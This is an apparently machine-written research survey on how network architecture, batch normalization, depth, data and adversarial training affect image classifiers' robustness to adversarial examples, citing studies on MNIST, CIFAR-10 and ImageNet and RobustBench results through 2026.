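A convolutional network that pools a 32×32 image down to a single position has a guarantee 32 times weaker than one that keeps all 1,024 positions. In the white and black dot task, a shift-invariant linear classifier was also 32 times easier to fool. But a weaker guarantee does not necessarily make a network less robust. At random weights, average pooling reduces the gradient.

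None of these results can show whether a fully connected network is more robust than a convolutional one of the same input size. They leave constant factors unspecified, so they could miss a threefold difference in robustness, which would matter greatly in practice.

### What training changes

The results for untrained networks matter only if they carry over to trained ones, and they partly do. Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and for most images gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. De Palma and colleagues trained a small residual network on the same task, and training hardly changed the distances for test images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance by roughly a factor of three.

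Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of input size by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to up to 256, copying each pixel into its new neighbours. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, so larger images were easier to attack, although clean accuracy stayed the same. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to revert to the gradients they had before training when given inputs away from the training images.

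Copying pixels makes this easy to understand for a fully connected layer. Suppose one pixel becomes two identical copies, whose weights start at different random values. Because the two inputs are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. An attacker can exploit that difference by raising one copy and lowering the other, which never happens in the training images. Weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks all weights, would gradually remove the difference.

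In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues found that weight decay removed the effect of image size. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 84 pixels a side and attacked fully connected networks with two hidden layers. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% to 47.6%. With weight decay tuned for each size, it was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. They conclude that vulnerability and input size are not inherently linked.

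They also suspect that the √d rule still held after training partly because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalization. Their results support this only in part. As images got larger, accuracy under attack fell more steeply in relative terms with batch normalization, from 22.9% to 6.1%, but it also fell without it. When they added weight decay, accuracy was almost the same at 56 and 84 pixels even with batch normalization (66.2% and 65.1%). Weight decay therefore seems to determine whether image size matters, while batch normalization lowers robustness at every size.

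### Batch normalization

Batch normalization takes the values that a unit produces for a batch of training images, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. Galloway and colleagues trained networks with and without it and attacked them with many-step ℓ∞ attacks:

| Network and dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
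|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

The WideResNet "without" batch normalization kept one batch normalization layer before its output. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were small. Galloway and colleagues state ε as 0.03, but they rescaled pixel values to the range −2 to 2, so this is about 2/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale.

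The fully connected network lost 44 percentage points to a single batch-normalized layer, more than any convolutional network in the table lost. So the harm does not depend on convolution. It also appears on ImageNet, where four pretrained VGG networks kept between 8.5 and 11 points less accuracy under PGD than versions without batch normalization. (This counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.)

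Their ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 are less reliable. They set the ℓ2 limit high enough to permit every change the ℓ∞ attacker may make, so true accuracy cannot be higher under the ℓ2 limit than under the ℓ∞ limit. Yet the VGG network without batch normalization scored 65.6% under the ℓ2 attack and 52.9% under the ℓ∞ attack, so the ℓ2 attack must have missed many adversarial examples that the ℓ∞ attack found.

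Gradient masking could distort the ℓ∞ comparison too. To check, Galloway and colleagues transferred adversarial examples between two 11-layer ImageNet networks, one with batch normalization and one without. The plain network was 58.8% accurate on examples made on the batch-normalized network, which was 42.4% accurate on examples made on the plain one. This agrees with the direct attacks, although it could also mean that plain networks produce examples that transfer better.

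It is less certain why batch normalization does harm. Galloway and colleagues argue that it discards information about how far apart inputs are, because each image's values depend on the other images in its batch. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Greg Yang and others, in which stacked batch-normalized layers make gradients grow exponentially with depth. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the harm instead to the estimated averages and standard deviations, which adversarial images shift.

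Given these results, batch normalization should have put the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage in the experiment of Kunhardt and colleagues, because a standard ResNet-50 has it after every convolution and a plain fully connected network has none. Yet the ResNet-50 scored highest. In the experiment of Singla and colleagues, batch normalization could account for much of the ResNets' deficit even if shift invariance had no effect, since on SVHN it alone lowered the VGG network's score by 17 points.

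Batch normalization also complicates their comparison of ImageNet networks, in which AlexNet was the most robust convolutional network. In tests by Galloway and colleagues, AlexNet kept 39.1% accuracy under attack, an 11-layer VGG without batch normalization kept 37.1%, and the same VGG with it kept 26.1%. Removing batch normalization therefore eliminates most of AlexNet's lead over the VGG and leaves little for shift invariance to explain, at least at the very small ε used in this test.

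### Depth, width and shortcuts

Each layer of a network can amplify a change to its input, so deeper networks might be easier to fool. But the measured effect of depth has no consistent direction. Galloway and colleagues report the following accuracies under ℓ∞ attack for VGG networks of increasing depth:

| Layers | CIFAR-10, no batch norm. | CIFAR-10, batch norm. | SVHN, batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|
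| 8 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 10% |
| 11 | 53.7% | 43.8% | 20.2% |
| 13 | 40.3% | 28.5% | 21.7% |
| 16 | – | 28.9% | 19.2% |
| 19 | – | 30.0% | 24.2% |

Deeper networks were generally easier to fool on CIFAR-10 but harder to fool on SVHN. On MNIST, fully connected networks without batch normalization became more robust with depth. With the standard starting weights, no CIFAR-10 network deeper than 13 layers would train without batch normalization.

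Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measures sensitivity by dividing the size of the change in a network's output by the size of the change in its input. In untrained convolutional networks, this ratio rose steeply with depth and fell moderately with width:

| Layers | 32 channels | 256 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 109 | 92 |
| 64 | 96 | 49 |

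Sensitivity grew by about 20% per layer between 4 and 32 layers. But every layer contained batch normalization, and Yang's analysis predicts exponential growth for such networks. The increase in the table may therefore be due more to batch normalization than to depth itself.

Training and shortcuts change the effect of depth. In ResNets trained on photographs of food, Kent found a ratio of 781 with 18 layers and 847 with 152, an increase of only 8%. But Kent's ratio depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on a network's adversarial examples, so it is a poor way to compare trained networks of different designs.

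The effect of shortcuts is just as hard to assess. On CIFAR-10, the 28-layer WideResNet kept 14.9% accuracy under attack, half as much as the 19-layer VGG with batch normalization. Galloway and colleagues noticed that residual networks were consistently less robust and called for experiments that isolate the effect of shortcuts. But in their ImageNet results, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which both have shortcuts and batch normalization, kept 31.1% and 34.8% accuracy, more than any of the four batch-normalized VGG networks.

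These differences are large, even though their direction is inconsistent. At the same small ε on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack ranged from 14.9% to 55.6% among Galloway and colleagues' convolutional networks. A study that attacks only one network of each type could therefore find either type more robust, depending on which convolutional network it uses.

### An experiment that would isolate convolution

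To measure the effect of convolution itself, an experiment would need fully connected, locally connected and convolutional versions of the same network. All three would have the same number of layers and units, the same normalization and weight decay, and no shortcuts or pooling. Comparing the fully and locally connected versions would measure the effect of locality, and comparing the locally connected and convolutional versions would measure the effect of weight sharing.

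The three versions cannot be matched in every respect, because with equal numbers of units they have very different numbers of weights. A second set of networks with equal numbers of weights would show whether this difference matters.

Clean accuracy is harder to match, because convolutional networks are more accurate on photographs. Stopping their training early would close the gap, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that early stopping also makes networks more robust. It would be better to save each network at many points in training and compare versions at equal clean accuracy. The attack should search for the smallest successful change to each image and not depend on the scale of the network's scores.

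The experiments by De Palma and colleagues meet some of these conditions. They attacked four untrained networks in the same way: a residual network, a LeNet-style network, a plain four-layer convolutional network, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. None had batch normalization. Distances followed the predicted scaling with image size in all four. However, the networks differed in depth and width, and the main tests on trained networks used only the residual design.

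The CIFAR-10 networks of Ortega Caro and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. The linear ones include all three versions at equal depth and with similar clean accuracy, but the attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so no differences in robustness were visible.

For those linear networks, the missing comparison could be calculated without an attack. If a network gives class i the score w<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>, the smallest ℓ∞ change that lets class j overtake class i is the difference between their scores divided by the sum of the absolute entries of w<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>. The smallest such value over all other classes is the image's exact distance to the decision boundary, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Calculating this distance for all three versions would show how much locality and weight sharing each change it, at least in networks without a nonlinearity.

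## Does the architecture still matter once networks are trained to resist attack?

Architecture still matters after adversarial training, but the training method and the amount of data usually matter more. There is little evidence on convolution itself, because hardly anyone has adversarially trained plain fully connected networks and compared them with convolutional ones. In the one direct comparison, on three small datasets, the convolutional network did better after adversarial training. No such comparison seems to exist for CIFAR-10.

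### Fully connected networks trained to resist attack

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It used the same training methods for both and tested them against the same attacks at the same ε. The training methods included adversarial training with PGD and a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that minimizes a provable upper bound on the network's loss under attack.

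The second method aims at certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof shows that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. These are the percentages for ℓ∞ changes on 1,000 test images, with the fully connected network first in each pair:

| Training and measure | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Traffic signs, ε = 4/255 |
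|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, under attack | 7.0 / 26.0 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 39.0 / 37.0 |
| Adversarial, under attack | 90.0 / 97.0 | 70.5 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 70.5 |
| Wong and Kolter's, certified | 89.1 / 95.6 | 67.2 / 67.6 | 67.0 / 63.4 |

After adversarial training, the convolutional network was ahead by five to eight points on all three datasets. Clean accuracy does not explain the gap on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the two networks differed by less than 0.2 points without an attack. With Wong and Kolter's method, the convolutional network kept a clear lead only on MNIST. The fully connected network was 3.6 points ahead on traffic signs, but 1,000 images are too few to be confident about a difference of that size.

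The results for ordinary training do not predict these gaps well. On traffic signs, the fully connected network led by two points when undefended but trailed by five after adversarial training. The undefended MNIST result is also relevant to the conflict between Kunhardt and colleagues and Singla and colleagues, since it shows a convolutional network beating a fully connected one under attacks much stronger than FGSM. The convolutional network ends in fully connected layers, as LeNet does, so it is probably far from exactly shift invariant.

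The choice of norm matters too. After adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks, the convolutional network was 9.3 points ahead on traffic signs and 0.8 points ahead on MNIST, but 0.5 points behind on Fashion-MNIST.

This comparison has the same weakness as Kunhardt and colleagues', because the convolutional network is also deeper. Another experiment suggests that depth alone has no consistent effect. It compared fully connected networks with one and ten hidden layers, both trained with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. With ten layers instead of one, the average ℓ2 change that an attack needed fell from 1.69 to 1.48 on MNIST and from 0.69 to 0.67 on traffic signs, but rose from 0.85 to 1.18 on Fashion-MNIST.

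For CIFAR-10, the 2018 paper left out fully connected networks because their clean accuracy was poor. *Parseval Networks* (2017) did train some, each with four hidden layers of 2,048 units and some of them adversarially, but mainly to show that its defence also works without convolution. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, 95 are convolutional, three are transformers that include convolutions, and none is fully connected. The large pretrained fully connected networks of Bachmann and colleagues would be natural candidates for adversarial training because they reach 95% clean accuracy, but nobody seems to have published an adversarially trained version.

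### Fully connected networks with a different kind of unit

A fully connected network can do well on CIFAR-10 if its units compute something other than a weighted sum. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) introduced units that output the ℓ∞ distance between their input x and a stored vector w, plus a constant:

u(x) = max<sub>i</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>| + b

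If no input value changes by more than ε, the output cannot change by more than ε either. The same holds for every later layer, including the class scores, so the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, any correctly classified image whose top score leads by more than 0.063 is provably safe, and checking this takes a single pass through the network.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that an L-infinity distance net can reach 100% certified accuracy on its training images with one hidden unit per image. Each unit stores an image, and the output layer scores each class as minus the distance to its nearest stored image. This works because CIFAR-10 images from different classes always differ by more than 0.21 in at least one value, over three times the required 0.063. But this network only memorizes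 the training set, so the proof does not guarantee anything about new images.

Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network that reached 40.06% certified accuracy on test images at ε = 8/255, at least five points more than earlier methods had achieved with conventional networks. RobustBench lists a five-layer convolutional network with 32.24% at the same ε. A fully connected network can therefore achieve competitive certified accuracy, although these two networks differ in their units as well as their connections.

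Training made a large difference here too. The same architecture had previously reached only 33.30%. The maximum in the formula provides little information for gradient descent, so training starts with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm, and gradually raises p. A smaller p weakens the guarantee, by a factor of d<sup>L/p</sup> for L layers of d units. For six layers of 5,120 units, that factor is about 600 at p = 8 and 1.05 at p = 1,000. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss so that the early, smooth stage would no longer harm the result.

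### Why deep networks may need shortcuts

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, argue that deep networks without residual shortcuts are generally not adversarially trainable. In their theory, as the gradient passes backwards through such a network, each layer multiplies the gradient's average squared size by a factor c, which is proportional to the variance of the weights. After L layers the factor is c<sup>L</sup>, so training works only if c stays close to 1. Careful initialization can set c close to 1 at the start of training.

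Adversarial training steadily shrinks the weights, because smaller weights make the output less sensitive to changes in the input. Smaller weights also reduce c, the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared gradient during backpropagation. In a 20-layer network without shortcuts, c = 0.9 leaves 12% of the squared gradient at the first layer, and c = 0.63 leaves only 0.01%. With shortcuts, the factor is 1 + c, which is never below 1, so the gradient does not vanish however small the weights become.

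Widening the network delays the problem because the weights shrink at a rate proportional to ε divided by the width. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a 20-layer network without shortcuts could not fit its training images with 256 units per layer but could with 512. Ordinary training worked at every depth and width that Kumano and colleagues tried.

The proof assumes very wide layers whose weights stay random and independent, which is reasonable only early in training. It measures the damage from an attack by how far the outputs move, and replaces this distance with an upper bound. The networks in the theory have no batch normalization, which might counteract the shrinking. The theorem about shortcuts concerns gradients, not robust accuracy on test images.

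All the layers in this theory are fully connected, so it does not favour convolution. If the theory is right, adversarial training should work on a deep fully connected network with shortcuts, and could fail on one without shortcuts for reasons unrelated to its lack of local filters.

### Where to put the layers

Researchers have measured the effects of design much more thoroughly among convolutional networks. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of channels and three stages of five residual blocks each. They varied the number of blocks per stage, adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10, and attacked the trained networks with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

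Adding parameters did not reliably make networks more robust. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed by around six points in robust accuracy. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage by 60% worked about as well, giving roughly 54% robust accuracy with 17 million parameters.

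Hanxun Huang and colleagues connect this with a theorem in which an upper bound on a random network's Lipschitz constant grows with width and depth. But a growing upper bound does not show that larger networks actually have larger Lipschitz constants, and it does not explain why extra blocks help in the early stages and hurt in the last. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the early layers need the capacity to learn from attacked images.

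*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study, covering more than 1,200 trained networks. Deep, narrow residual networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones that used the same number of arithmetic operations per image. The study also introduced a redesigned residual block. In a network of about 270 million parameters, the new block raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 54.5% to 57.8%, with almost no change in the number of parameters or operations.

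Designs that help ordinary training do not always help adversarial training. Squeeze-and-excitation, a component that rescales each channel, usually improves clean accuracy, but the standard version lowered robust accuracy by about half a point. Adding a shortcut around it changed this loss to a gain of about one point.

The size of the grid before the final pooling matters too. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that averaging over more positions cancels more of a disturbance. If the disturbances at different positions are independent and average zero, going from a 4×4 grid to an 8×8 grid halves their typical effect. But an attacker can push every position in the same direction so that nothing cancels, which makes the paper's experiments better evidence than its proof. In those experiments, enlarging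 the grid improved both clean and robust accuracy in AlexNet, VGG16 and two 18-layer ResNets. Averaging over more positions had the opposite effect in the padding experiment of Singla and colleagues, which did not use adversarial training.

### Transformers and patches

Vision transformers and all-MLP models such as MLP-Mixer share weights across patches, so their results do not show how robust a plain fully connected network would be. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 contains no all-MLP models.

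Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared adversarially trained convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, had 46.2% robust accuracy. XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutions, had 41.7%, and DeiT, a plain transformer, had 35.6%. A plain ResNet-50 had 36.7%, but a slightly modified one reached 44.0%. Robust accuracy varied more among the convolutional networks than between the plain transformer and the plain ResNet-50.

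To find out which modifications mattered, Croce and Hein changed a ResNet-50 one feature at a time. They used a shorter training schedule, so the accuracies are lower:

| ResNet-50 with | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| A smooth nonlinearity (GELU) | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| A first layer of separate patches | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Wider layers with one filter per channel | 28.5% | 19.6% |
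| All three | 35.0% | 38.2% |

No single change made much difference to ℓ∞ robustness, and with 1,000 test images, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Together, the changes added seven points, so testing components one at a time can miss their combined effect.

The ℓ2 column measures resistance to a kind of attack the networks were not trained against. The patch layer alone doubled robust accuracy on this measure. In the main comparison, the transformers also did best on it, with 40.1% and 45.3%, against 30.6% for ConvNeXt and 15.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Ranking networks only by their robustness to the training attack can therefore miss large differences under other attacks.

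However, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made ConvNeXts and transformers more robust by replacing the first layer, which splits the image into separate patches, with a short stack of ordinary convolutions. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks improved, and robustness to attacks not used in training improved even more. With the new layers, ConvNeXt was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks and the transformer was the most robust to the others.

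### Architecture, size, data and compute

The most robust models usually combine a new design with more parameters, more images and longer training. The following pairs of results, for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, change mainly one of these. Results for WideResNets and the ResNet-18 come from RobustBench, except the one for the new residual block, which is from Shihua Huang and colleagues. Results involving ViT, the standard vision transformer, come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

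| What changes | From | To | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 | ViT-B | 70.7% → 71.3% |
| Architecture | Standard residual block | Redesigned block | 54.5% → 57.8% |
| Model size | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-70-16 | 56.7% → 64.2% |
| Model size | ViT-B | ViT-L | 71.3% → 72.2% |
| Data (WideResNet-70-16) | CIFAR-10 only | Extra images | 57.1% → 65.9% |
| Data (ViT-B) | CIFAR-10 only | 90% synthetic images | 56.9% → 73.8% |
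| Training length (ViT-B) | 2,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs | 71.3% → 72.5% |
| Training method (WideResNet-34-10) | 2018 | 2022 | 44.0% → 58.0% |

The rows for the redesigned block and the synthetic images report scores under 40-step attacks, while the other rows use AutoAttack or the strongest known attack. The gains also depend on the starting point, so they cannot be added up. Still, the three largest gains come from data and training methods. Synthetic images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 raised the transformer's score by 17 points.

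Architecture accounts for little of the result that Wu and colleagues present as a victory for transformers. With both networks trained on the same 50 million synthetic images for 2,000 epochs, ViT-B beat WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points. Changing the weight that the transformer's training placed on robustness relative to clean accuracy moved its result by as much. ViT-B's more convincing advantage is efficiency, since it has about a third of the parameters and needs a little over half the operations per image.

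Their best model, a ViT-L trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 74.97%, 3.7 points higher than the 2,000-epoch ViT-B. By their reported training speeds, it took about 16 times as much computing time to train.

The pattern may differ on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links recent progress on CIFAR-10 to added images and on ImageNet to larger models. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench used no extra training data.

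### The standings in 2026

In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues' transformer, published in 2025, has a higher robust accuracy of 74.97% but is not on that leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench model is a WideResNet-70-16, with 42.66% robust accuracy, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

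MeanSparse, a step added to a network after training, briefly seemed to put the WideResNet-94-16 ahead by raising its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, the figure in Bunzel's comparison. Attacks that approximate the gradient through the added step reduced this to 73.10%, lower than the same network's accuracy without MeanSparse. So even AutoAttack can overstate robustness by more than the gap between leading architectures.

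This correction also casts doubt on the best ImageNet figure. In Bunzel's July 2026 list, a Swin-L, a large transformer, ranks first with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. That model also uses MeanSparse, whose results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell by two to three points under stronger attacks.

Further scaling should raise robust accuracy, but perhaps not to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a study of WideResNets in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some attacked images also fool people, so the original label is no longer a fair test of any network.
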